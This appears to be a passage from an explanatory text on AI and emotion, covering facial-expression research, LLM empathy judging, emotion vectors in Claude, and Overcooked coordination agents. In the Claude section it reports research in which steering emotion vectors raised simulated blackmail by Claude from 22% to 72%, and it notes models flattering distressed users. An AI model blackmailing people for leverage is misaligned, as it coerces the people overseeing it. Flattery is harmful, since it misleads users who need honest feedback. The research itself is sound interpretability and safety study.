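When Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research, they found no study that had measured how people in small, remote societies move their faces during emotional episodes. Researchers had mostly shown such people photographs and asked what they saw. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea and Maori in New Zealand took the wide-eyed, gasping face, which Americans call fear, as a sign of anger or a threat. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* likewise found little evidence of universal emotion perception in two studies in northern Tanzania. A classifier trained on American labels might therefore label a threatening face as fearful.

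Faces can still be informative. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used neural networks to analyse 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan. It identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences, and a second network measured the movements behind them. A system that looks for many graded movements can pick up information that a list of six standard faces misses. But all three regions are industrialised, so the study can't make up for the lack of research in remote societies. A pattern across thousands of videos may also be too weak to determine what one person is feeling.

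Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act (2024) has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so the ban generally doesn't cover software that analyses only the wording of an email. It also doesn't cover a system that detects a pilot's fatigue, because the Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion.

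The Act's preamble gives limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as scientific reasons for the ban. Barrett and colleagues judged the evidence by the same three criteria. The preamble also mentions the imbalance of power in workplaces and schools. An employee at the call centre can't easily refuse to be filmed, however accurate the software is. Better classifiers would therefore remove only some of the reasons for the ban.

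### Predicting emotions on a game show

The actors' study suggests that people use the situation to interpret a face. According to appraisal theories, an emotion depends on how someone evaluates an event, for example whether they wanted it, expected it or could have prevented it. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which observers first infer these evaluations from a face and only then name an emotion. A system could also infer the evaluations from the event, without seeing a face.

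In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) built such a system for *Golden Balls*, a British game show. Two players, Arthur and Bella, both promise to split a pot of money. Each then secretly chooses whether to split or steal it. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that player takes everything. If both steal, they get nothing.

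The model first infers what Arthur wants from what he chose, by the same kind of inverse planning as in the food-truck study. Leaving out some details, the value of an outcome to Arthur is

U = w₁ × (his winnings) − w₂ × (his lead over Bella) − w₃ × (her lead over him)

where w₁ is how much he cares about money, w₂ how much he minds taking more than his share and w₃ how much he minds being left behind. He works out the expected value of each choice from his belief about what Bella will do, and chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with λ in place of β.

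Suppose the pot is $100,000, which we count as 1, and Arthur thinks there is an 80% chance that Bella will split. A greedy Arthur cares only about money (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0), while a fair Arthur also minds taking more than his share (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1). To keep the calculation simple, we assume neither minds getting less than Bella.

- If Arthur splits, he expects 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, whichever person he is.
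- If the greedy Arthur steals, he expects 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.
- If the fair Arthur steals, he expects 0.8 × (1 − 1) = 0, because his lead over Bella cancels the pleasure of the money.

With λ = 5, the greedy Arthur splits with probability e² / (e² + e⁴), or 0.12, and the fair Arthur with probability e² / (e² + e⁰), or 0.88. If an observer considers both types equally likely and then sees Arthur split, the probability that Arthur is fair rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

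The model then compares what happened with what Arthur expected and with what could have happened. The last row lists emotions that human observers predicted for a player in Arthur's position.

| After Arthur splits | Bella splits | Bella steals |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur's winnings | $50,000 | $0 |
| Compared with the $40,000 he expected | +$10,000 | −$40,000 |
| Compared with Bella making the other choice | +$50,000 | −$50,000 |
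| Compared with stealing himself | −$50,000 | $0 |
| Emotions predicted | Joy, relief, gratitude | Disappointment, envy, contempt |

When both players split, the fourth row predicts regret for the greedy Arthur, who could have taken another $50,000 by stealing. The fair Arthur has nothing to regret, because stealing would have been worth 0 to him instead of 0.5. The model can therefore predict different emotions for the same outcome, depending on what it inferred about the player from his choice.

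The full model also includes reputation. *Golden Balls* has an audience, and the model represents a player as weighing the money against what he expects viewers to conclude about his values if he steals. Houlihan and colleagues added reputation because they expected emotions such as embarrassment and pride to depend on it.

The last step turns these comparisons into emotions. The researchers asked 554 people to predict how strongly players would feel each of 20 emotions, and the model learned from their predictions which comparisons went with which emotion. Envy, for example, depended on how much a player minded being behind and on how much better off he would have been if the other player had split.

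They then tested the model on predictions by another 1,512 people, who saw a photograph and a short description of each player, such as "Software engineer at Google". The model used separate raters' judgements of how much each player seemed to care about money, fairness and reputation. Its predictions had a concordance of 0.85 with the observers', where 1 means the two sets of numbers are identical. When Houlihan and colleagues stopped the model from learning anything from the player's choice, the figure fell to 0.76. With money as the player's only motive, it fell to 0.66, and this version of the model largely failed to predict envy, guilt, gratitude and respect. It also got joy wrong, since observers expected a player who split a given pot and took half to feel about as much joy as one who stole it all.

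Observers thought that the engineer cared more about not being taken advantage of than a city councillor did, even when both men had chosen to split. The model therefore predicted that the engineer would feel more envy if the other player stole, and the observers predicted the same. The observers had never met either man, so these differences came from stereotypes about jobs and faces.

Houlihan and colleagues say they modelled how observers think about emotions, not what players feel. As in the food-truck study, they compared the model only with onlookers' judgements, and they didn't ask any player how they felt. Some evidence suggests that this general approach can predict people's own reports. Houlihan and colleagues cite a study of 6,000 real-life events in which a simple classifier picked the emotion the person had reported, from 14 choices, 51% of the time. But the classifier relied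 on human ratings of 25 features of each event, which a system on its own would have to work out. Working them out is unusually easy in the game show, because the payoffs are public and each player has only two options.

### Judging whether a reply is empathetic

Most conversations about feelings have no known payoffs. For example, a man might write that his manager ignored him again, and a friend has to find something helpful to say in reply. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can judge such replies. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026.

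The study used 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four collections, in which one party described a problem and the other offered support. Three communication experts, three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and many lay people answered three to nine questions about each conversation, such as how far the supporter encouraged the other party to say more. The three models gave similar answers, so the main results use Gemini's.

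Simple percentages would have been a poor measure of agreement. If almost every reply deserves a 1, two raters who always give a 1 will agree nearly every time without reading anything. Kumar and colleagues instead used weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two raters' scores) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose two raters score ten replies from 0 to 2. Both give four replies a 0 and another four a 2. On the ninth reply the first rater gives 0 and the second gives 1, and on the tenth they give 2 and 0. The squared differences add up to 1 + 4 = 5, an average of 0.5 per reply. If we paired the two raters' scores at random, the average would be 1.9. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.5/1.9, or 0.74. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

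Across all 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between lay people and the experts. The table shows five of the questions.

| What the supporter did | Between experts | Gemini and experts | Lay people and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged the other party to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Gave practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
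| Validated the other party's emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Showed understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Dismissed the other party's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Gemini's answers were compared with the middle of three expert ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's rating, so its slightly higher median doesn't mean that it was a better judge than the experts. Gemini also had an advantage over the lay people, because its instructions explained the researchers' view of empathy and included three examples with expert scores.

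Experts and Gemini were most consistent when they could point to something in the text, such as a question or advice. The last row is the most worrying for anyone who wants to use a model to supervise chatbots, because a supervisor should catch dismissive replies. In one conversation, the supporter wrote that "we all wish things were different". The experts read this as dismissive because it treated a personal problem as something everybody has. Lay people disagreed about it, and one thought it validated the other person's emotions.

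### Who decides whether someone felt understood

The experts in this study were three of its authors. They agreed reasonably well about what counts as empathetic communication, but this doesn't show that they knew how the recipients felt. For one of the four collections, Kumar and colleagues could compare the ratings with those of the people who had asked for support. On six questions, such as how far a reply made the recipient feel understood, the median kappa with the recipients' own ratings was 0.33 for lay people and 0.11 for the experts.

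Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and lay people may seem to agree because both give generous scores out of politeness. That is possible, but a recipient knows better than an expert who reads the exchange later whether he felt understood. A model that matches the experts' scores might help a trainee write good replies but still be a poor guide to whether those replies comfort anyone.

In another of the collections, participants supported an artificial partner that described a worry about work. Raters could still judge whether a reply validated the partner's emotions, because they were judging only the words. All 200 conversations were in English, so the study also can't show whether the models would recognise good support in other cultures, such as one where direct questions about feelings are rude.

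Writing a supportive reply is a different skill from judging one. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) note in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* that people often judge a language model's replies to be more empathetic than a human's when they don't know who wrote them. They also find a "silent empathy effect", in which people feel empathy for someone but fail to express it. Participants who practised with a language model and received personal feedback came closer to recommended ways of expressing empathy than those who watched a general video or had no training. How empathetic a message sounds is therefore not a reliable sign of what its writer feels, whether the writer is a friend or a chatbot.

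The judging study cites 2024 research by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which found that an AI system's replies can help people feel heard, but less so when they are labelled as AI-written. People seem to want more from a supporter than good wording, perhaps the knowledge that somebody chose to spend time on them. Blind ratings can't measure this because they hide who the supporter was.

Even so, many people turn to AI for support. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults and 13% of adolescents had used AI for emotional support or mental health advice. Some of them will need to hear something unwelcome. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), Matthew Groh, one of the researchers on both studies, warns that models can validate too much, as in "You did everything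 right, this had nothing to do with you". A model may correctly recognise that someone is hurt and still fail them by flattering them when they were partly to blame.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Researchers can also look for emotions inside a model. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of text. The researchers checked whether anything in these numbers corresponds to fear, joy or despair.

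The researchers chose 171 words for emotions and, for each one, had Claude write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling that emotion. To find the "afraid" vector, they averaged the activations over the stories about fear and subtracted the average over all the emotions. Suppose there were only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for fear and (1, 2) over all the emotions. The vector would be (2, −1), and a new text would activate "afraid" to the extent that its activations pointed in that direction. The researchers also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

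The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. One test changed only the number in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", from a safe dose to a dangerous one, and the activations changed with it. Claude had evidently connected the number with its consequences, which a program that counted words like "scared" could not do.

Here the model recognises the emotion a situation calls for, which may differ from what the user feels. Someone who has taken a dangerous dose by mistake may be calm, for example. In a further test, the researchers wrote twelve messages, including one about a dog that had died that morning, and the vectors matched the emotions they had in mind. Because the messages were invented, the test could not compare the vectors with the feelings of a real owner, who might have felt grief, guilt or relief that the dog was no longer in pain.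 *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that Claude has separate representations for the emotion of whoever is speaking and that of the other party, so it can at least distinguish a user's apparent distress from the tone of its own reply.

The vectors also influence what Claude does. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of 64 activities, such as formatting data or helping someone defraud the elderly, and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used for chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher, and those that activated "hostile" lower. To test whether the vectors caused this, the researchers added a vector to Claude's activations while it read about some of the activities, a technique called steering. Adding "blissful" raised their scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On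 the usual Elo scale, if Claude had previously chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and about 15% with "hostile" added.

Steering can affect more serious choices. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes an experiment from the same report in which Claude had an opportunity for blackmail in a simulated company. Strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, while steering the other way reduced it to zero.

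Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion. They stress that this doesn't imply that Claude feels anything. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think that even this weaker claim goes too far. In their view, an emotion interprets a situation in light of what matters to the individual and reorganises how the individual thinks and acts. When people are frightened, for example, their attention narrows, they make decisions faster and their bodies prepare to run.

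They accept that Claude responds flexibly to context but object to the claim that each emotion has one consistent vector. Brain studies find that instances of fear vary a great deal between people and occasions, so they argue that a stable vector looks more like the concept of fear than fear itself. This conclusion is reasonable, but the contrast with the brain is weaker than it seems, because averaging over 1,200 stories would produce a single vector even if the individual stories differed widely.

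Goldenberg and Gross argue that the vectors don't reorganise Claude's processing, because Claude does the same fixed sequence of calculations whichever vectors are active, so nothing narrows or speeds up. The sequence is fixed, but the weight a language model gives to each earlier word depends on its activations, which steering can change. Researchers could measure whether the "afraid" vector makes Claude concentrate on threats in a text, but Goldenberg and Gross offer no measurement either way. They say lasting changes in attention, speed and type of response would persuade them. They wouldn't require a body, since they already think a crowd can be afraid when its members' attention narrows to the same threat and they make decisions faster.

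## Cooperating with an unfamiliar human partner in Overcooked

In the cooking game Overcooked, both players know the goal from the start, whereas the Minecraft assistant had to work out what its partner wanted to build. The challenge is to coordinate their actions. Researchers use the game to study zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a partner without having trained or practiced with them.

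### How two good cooks get in each other's way

Two chefs share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They have to put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, fetch a dish, fill it and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup usually earns 20 points, and both chefs receive the same score. At each step, a chef can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The chefs can't stand on the same square, and if both try to enter one at once, neither moves.

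This is a game of pure common interest, but most kitchens allow several good ways to divide the work. In the Coordination Ring layout, the chefs walk around a central counter. They stay out of each other's way if they follow the same convention, either clockwise or anticlockwise. If they go in opposite directions, they meet head-on and one has to back up.

The other four standard kitchens pose different problems. Cramped Room has one pot and very little floor space. Asymmetric Advantages gives the two chefs unequal access to ingredients and equipment. Forced Coordination separates them with a counter, so one has to pass things to the other. Counter Circuit has a long counter in the middle, and passing onions across it is quicker than carrying them around it.

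### Why practice with a copy fails

In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself as its partner. If π is the agent's policy, training maximises J(π, π), the expected score when both chefs follow π. Suppose an agent starts, by chance, with a slight tendency to go clockwise. Its copy has the same tendency, so going clockwise causes fewer collisions and lets the pair deliver more soup. Training then strengthens the tendency until the agent always goes clockwise. Another training run could just as easily produce an agent that always goes anticlockwise. Each agent plays well with its own copy, but the two block each other when paired.

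Self-play works much better in games of pure conflict, such as Go, than in cooperative games. In a game of pure conflict, a strategy that no opponent can exploit is safe against everyone, however they learned to play. Cooperative games have no such guarantee, because the best action depends on what the partner is about to do.

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in simulation. They trained ten self-play agents from different random starting points, then paired each agent with a copy of itself and with each of the other nine. The table shows the average scores.

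| Kitchen | With a copy | With another self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 |

Each soup is worth 20 points, so the agents in Coordination Ring served about fourteen soups with a copy of themselves and two with a stranger. The problem gets worse as the number of possible conventions grows. In another task, four agents start in the middle of a grid, and each must reach a different one of four destinations. There are 24 ways to assign the destinations, and self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves but only 77 with strangers.

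A self-play agent trains with copies of itself, so people are unfamiliar partners. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced this version of Overcooked as a research tool and found that self-play agents played well with copies of themselves but poorly with people. They then recorded people playing together, trained a network to imitate them, and used that network as the agent's practice partner. Agents trained this way cooperated better with people.

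Recordings of human play are expensive, though, and later studies still rely on those Carroll and colleagues released, which contain only 12 to 19 trials for each kitchen. A network trained on so little data can stall in situations the recordings don't cover. Much of the later research has therefore tried to prepare agents to work with people without human data.

### The lever game

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) use a simpler game to explain the problem. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers, without talking, and are paid only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9.

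Two copies trained together will settle on one of the nine identical levers and earn 1 every time. A stranger trained the same way may have settled on any of the nine, so the chance of a match is one in nine and the expected reward is about 0.11. The tenth lever is unique. If both strangers recognise this and pull it, they each earn 0.9.

Other-Play builds this reasoning into training. A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine equal levers. During training, the program applies a randomly chosen symmetry φ to the partner's policy before each game, and the agent maximises

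E[J(π, φ(π))]

where E is the average over the symmetries. An agent that always pulls the third lever now has a partner that pulls any of the nine with equal probability, so its habit earns only 0.11. The odd lever keeps its place under every relabelling and still earns 0.9. If the agent pulls the odd lever with probability p and one of the others the rest of the time, it expects 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9. At p = 0.5 this is 0.25, so splitting its choices is much worse than always pulling the odd lever.

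Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Players can give teammates a limited number of hints about their cards. The team tries to build five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. A perfect score is 25, and in the usual research version a team that makes three mistakes scores 0.

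Self-play agents often turn hints into a private code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which the hint "blue" means "play the first card from the left." The code works between copies of the same agent, but a stranger would think the hint was about blue cards.

Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) note in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* that the colours in Hanabi can be relabelled in 120 ways without changing the game. Other-Play relabels the partner's colours at random, so the agent's "blue" reaches the partner as "blue" in only a fifth of games. A code that gives each colour its own meaning therefore fails most of the time. A rule that any colour hint means "play your leftmost card" still works, because it doesn't depend on which colour the agent names. Hu and colleagues report that their Other-Play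 agents could play Hanabi with people as well as with other AI systems.

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which is computationally hard to find. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for this list by training a series of agents together, each of which learns to respond well to the one below it. The series starts from random play, which contains no private code to learn. The paper reports competitive results with unfamiliar agents and with a program that imitates human players.

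Removing the symmetries doesn't always leave a single answer either. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, analyse a game in which two players choose between levers twice, seeing each other's first choice before the second. If their first choices match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Each plan works perfectly if both players follow it, and renaming the levers changes neither plan. Two agents trained separately with Other-Play could therefore adopt different plans and fail in the second round.

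The method also assumes that the partner reasons in the same way, but people have their own conventions. Suppose some people always pull the leftmost lever, which pays 1, and everyone else pulls the odd one. The leftmost lever is then the better choice if more than 47% of people pull it. An agent can't infer from the rules what share of people do so, so it needs some knowledge of people.

### Practising with many partners

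Overcooked kitchens are rarely symmetrical, so relabelling covers few of the habits that cause trouble there. A more common approach is to train the agent with partners that have different habits. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) call their version Fictitious Co-Play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They train several self-play agents from different random starting points and save copies of each at various stages of training to form a pool of partners ranging from unskilled to skilled. They then freeze the pool and train a new agent with partners drawn from it. The agent maximises E[J(π, π_p)], where π_p is the partner's policy and E is the average over the pool.

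An agent that always moves clockwise now earns little reward, because some partners go the other way. It does better if it watches which way its partner is going and adjusts. Strouse and colleagues report that their agents scored significantly higher than self-play agents when paired with either unfamiliar agents or real people. Their agents also did better than agents trained with an imitation of human players, and people strongly preferred them as partners.

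The partners in such a pool differ in skill and habits, but they all share the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can make cooperation fail. In a kitchen where either onions or tomatoes could make a valid soup, a player who disliked onions picked up only tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, producing mixed soups that matched no order and earned nothing. Yu and colleagues therefore add practice partners with their own hidden reward functions, such as one that gets extra reward for handling tomatoes.

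Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, trained the partners in the pool to adopt different conventions rather than many versions of the same habit. They tested the resulting agent, CoMeDi, with 25 people in Coordination Ring. It was the only agent whose average score exceeded 3.25, the average for people playing with an expert human. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The participants followed several conventions, so an agent that had learned one typical human habit would have clashed with some of them.

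Kang and colleagues produce variety by making parts of the kitchen costly for the practice partners. A partner loses points for coming close to a chosen state:

R′ = R − α / (d + ε)

Here R is the normal reward, d is the distance from the blocked state, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the penalty applies to one passage, for example, the partner learns to cook by another route. The main agent receives the normal reward and has to work with whichever route its partner takes. The program gradually stops blocking states that are essential to cooking, such as picking up a dish, because the agent learns little from a partner that can't cook.

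### Practising in many kitchens

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) keep self-play but train the agent on a huge number of program-generated kitchen layouts, with the onions, pots and serving counters in different places. A habit such as "take the pot on the right" fails in a kitchen with no pot on the right, so the agent has to learn more general ways to cooperate. Jha and colleagues report that this prepares agents for new kitchens and new partners, including humans, and argue that it challenges the view that self-play is insufficient.

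Later tests have been less favourable. The table shows scores from Kang and colleagues for agents paired with unfamiliar partners trained by the same method, again in simulation.

| Kitchen | Many partners (Fictitious Co-Play) | Many kitchens | Blocked states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 140 | 81 | 160 |

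Changing the kitchen beat plain self-play in all four layouts but did worse than Fictitious Co-Play in three. Kang and colleagues developed the method in the last column and tuned its settings for each environment, which may have helped it. Pairing agents from separate runs of the same method is also an imperfect test, because if every run produces the same convention, the agents will do well together but may still cooperate poorly with people.

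Self-play can produce a convention that works in every kitchen. Suppose two agents earn a reward only when both stand on the same one of two goals. Two copies of an agent could learn to always choose the goal nearer the top of the screen, wherever the goals are. A stranger who always chooses the goal nearer the left will often pick the other one, and neither will earn the reward.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a task of this kind, with new partners and new goal locations. Agents trained in many environments by self-play scored about half as much as agents that also trained with many partners. Agents trained in a single environment failed when the goals moved, even if they had trained with many partners.

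### Combining the two, with 73 people

Zhang and colleagues call their method Cross-Environment Co-Play, or CECP. They first train self-play agents across generated kitchens and save early, middle and late versions of each. They then freeze these partners and train a new agent with them, varying both the partner and the kitchen. The objective is

E[J_m(π, π_p)]

where J_m is the expected score in kitchen m, and the average is over both kitchens and partners.

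Jha and colleagues had tried to combine the two kinds of variety without much success. Zhang and colleagues added a task in which the agent, after choosing its own action, predicts what the kitchen will look like one step later. If its partner is standing by the pot with an onion, the agent can correctly predict how many onions will be in the pot only if it expects the partner to drop the onion in. Training therefore rewards the agent for learning about its partner as well as the rules of the kitchen.

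The researchers recruited 73 people aged 19 to 72 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. After a tutorial, each person was assigned to one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, and played one game of 200 time steps with each of six kinds of agent, in random order. Across both kitchens, people scored significantly higher on average with CECP than with any of the other five. They also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

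This result is stronger because CECP had never practised in either kitchen, while four of the other agents had trained specifically in the layout where they played with a person. But the two kitchens contained the same kinds of equipment as the generated ones, and people played only one short game with each agent. CECP again did best in 100 further generated kitchens, but Zhang and colleagues tested it there only with simulated partners.

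CECP did better with people than Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi, although its practice partners were no more varied. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each pool behaved in the same situations, on a scale where 0 means they all act alike. Over the five kitchens, CECP's pool averaged 0.30, compared with 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.43 for CoMeDi. Variety alone therefore doesn't explain CECP's advantage, which may come from practising in many kitchens, predicting the next state, or both.

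### What predicting the partner adds

CECP's internal activity contains information about how skilled its partner is. Zhang and colleagues could estimate from it whether a simulated partner was an early, middle or late version, and the estimate improved during the game. When they applied the same method to games with people, the people classified as "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, but classification and reported experience were only loosely related.

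The agent also acts differently with partners of different skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, it holds an onion while the nearer pot has one onion and the other has two. With a skilled partner, it tends to use the nearer pot, which still needs two, since the partner will probably bring the last onion. With a weak partner, it tends to go to the pot that needs only one, so that at least one soup starts cooking. CECP seems to learn more about general skill than about what a particular partner intends to do next.

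When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, CECP's scores with unfamiliar simulated partners fell clearly. Kang and colleagues' method also includes a form of partner prediction, and removing it reduced the score in Counter Circuit from 168 to 142. Removing the partners with blocked states reduced the score to 38, so the variety of partners mattered much more than prediction in that system. Neither team repeated these tests with people.

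*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Beiwen Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), includes such a test. Their agent follows if-then rules that a language model wrote. One set of rules predicts what the partner will do, and another uses the prediction to choose the agent's action. If a soup is ready and the partner seems about to deliver it, the agent fetches onions for the next one instead of going for the same soup.

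The researchers tested three versions with human players. The full version had the highest average score in all five kitchens. In the second-best version, the language model reasoned about the partner while writing the rules, but the finished rules didn't use a prediction to choose actions. The version with no partner prediction did worst.

With AI partners, the version with no prediction was again the worst in every setting, but the full version scored lower than the intermediate version in six of ten settings. Beiwen Zhang and colleagues suggest that rules based on predictions may be less reliable when a partner's actions are hard to interpret. If so, testing only with AI partners could lead researchers to discard a component that helps people.

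### Human stand-ins and real people

Most scores in this field come from games played with simulated partners. Some of these partners are agents trained by the same method as the agent being tested, or by another method. Others are "human proxies", networks trained to imitate recorded human play. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) tested two agents with both a human proxy and real people, so the two kinds of evidence can be compared.

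The IAD agent has a small set of skills, each a pattern of behaviour lasting several steps. One part of the agent selects a skill based on the partner's behaviour, and another part carries it out. During training, the agent receives a bonus for making its skills differ from each other, because otherwise they tend to become the same. In the Coordination Ring layout, for instance, IAD adjusted its movements to whether its human partner was going clockwise or anticlockwise.

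Ahmad and colleagues compared IAD with HiPT, an earlier agent that also selects among skills. They recruited 30 people, of whom 24 completed a session of about 20 minutes with each agent. The table shows the average scores.

| Kitchen | HiPT with proxy | HiPT with people | IAD with proxy | IAD with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 93 | 80 | 149 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 66 | 136 | 124 | 198 |
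| Coordination Ring | 78 | 46 | 97 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 35 | 40 | 44 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 25 | 20 | 35 | 35 |

IAD beat HiPT in every kitchen with both human and proxy partners, so results with the proxy ranked the two agents correctly. However, they predicted the scores with people poorly. People did much better than the proxy in Asymmetric Advantages and much worse in Coordination Ring, where collisions matter more. The length of the games could explain some of the difference. With people, IAD's scores in the table are 30% to 75% higher than HiPT's, although Ahmad and colleagues describe the improvement as 22% to 47%.

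Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, studied larger teams. During training, their agent earns a bonus for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely, such as putting an onion within a teammate's reach. Ten people each played with an agent, and another twenty formed ten teams of two people and one agent. Both groups played in three kitchens.

The table brings together the 2026 studies that compared a new agent with other teams' methods in games with real people.

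| Study | People | Kitchens | Result for the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 2 | Higher average score than five other agents |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | 5 | Highest score in every kitchen |
| Ahmad and colleagues | 24 | 5 | Higher score than one other agent in every kitchen |
| Sheng and Paleja | 30 | 3 | Significantly higher in 4 of 12 comparisons |

In each study, the researchers who designed the winning agent also ran the comparison. No study tested all four new agents with the same people, so the results can't show which is best. They do support the view that training with varied partners helps agents cooperate with people, since the agents that did well all trained this way in some form. Kang and colleagues also counted collisions between the human and the agent. Their agent had the fewest per soup delivered, which suggests that its higher scores came partly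 from better coordination, not only from faster cooking.

Sheng and Paleja's results are the most mixed. Their agent outperformed two earlier agents most clearly in kitchens where a soup requires a long chain of steps by different players. In one such kitchen, pairs of one person and one agent scored an average of 251 with the new agent, compared with 217 and 174 with the earlier ones. Teams of two people and one agent scored significantly higher with the new agent only in Forced Coordination, where they scored 479, compared with 435 and 423 with the earlier agents.

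### From the kitchen to the workplace

None of these experiments took place in a workplace, and most of them compare one agent with another. An employer would want to know whether a person does better with the agent than alone or with another person. CoMeDi's test comes closest to answering this, because it included scores for people playing alone and with a human expert. But it covered only one kitchen, and an agent that helps a person score higher in Overcooked may still slow them down in an office.

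Overcooked may also make cooperation look harder than it is. Sheng and Paleja didn't let their participants speak, and the agents couldn't discuss a plan either. Two people in a real kitchen can settle which way to walk in a few words. Language models could let agents do the same, but a model that has to write out its reasoning before each move may respond too slowly. Beiwen Zhang and colleagues avoid this delay by using a language model only to write the rules their agent follows. Their agent made decisions 97% faster than two agents that consulted a language model during play.

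Coordination can also improve if the person understands the agent better. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) adds arrows to the screen that show where the AI chef will probably move next. A person who sees that the agent is heading for the left pot can take the other one, even if the agent has no model of its partner. A warehouse robot could similarly project its route onto the floor.

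In other ways, Overcooked is easier than work. The score is visible, everyone agrees on it, and it covers almost everything that matters in the game. The player who wanted tomatoes is an exception, and an agent trained with many partners failed to cooperate with that player. At work, people often care about how they do a job as well as how quickly they finish it. A cook may want to practise making the soup even though the machine would be faster. An agent that predicts the cook's next move perfectly could still use the prediction to reach the pot first, which would deprive the cook of that practice.

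Better scores also don't guarantee that people will rely on an agent. Participants in Sheng and Paleja's study trusted machine teammates less than human ones. Someone who doesn't trust the machine to bring a dish may fetch one too, leaving nobody to put the next onions in the pot.

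## How Cicero negotiated with people in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players talk constantly and only partly want the same things, unlike in Overcooked, where both players share a score and cannot talk. In 2022, Meta entered a program called Cicero in an online Diplomacy league. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues reported in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero's average score was more than double that of its human opponents.

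### Promises that nobody has to keep

Each player runs a European power in the years before the First World War and moves armies and fleets around a map with 34 supply centres. A player who controls 18 of them wins outright.

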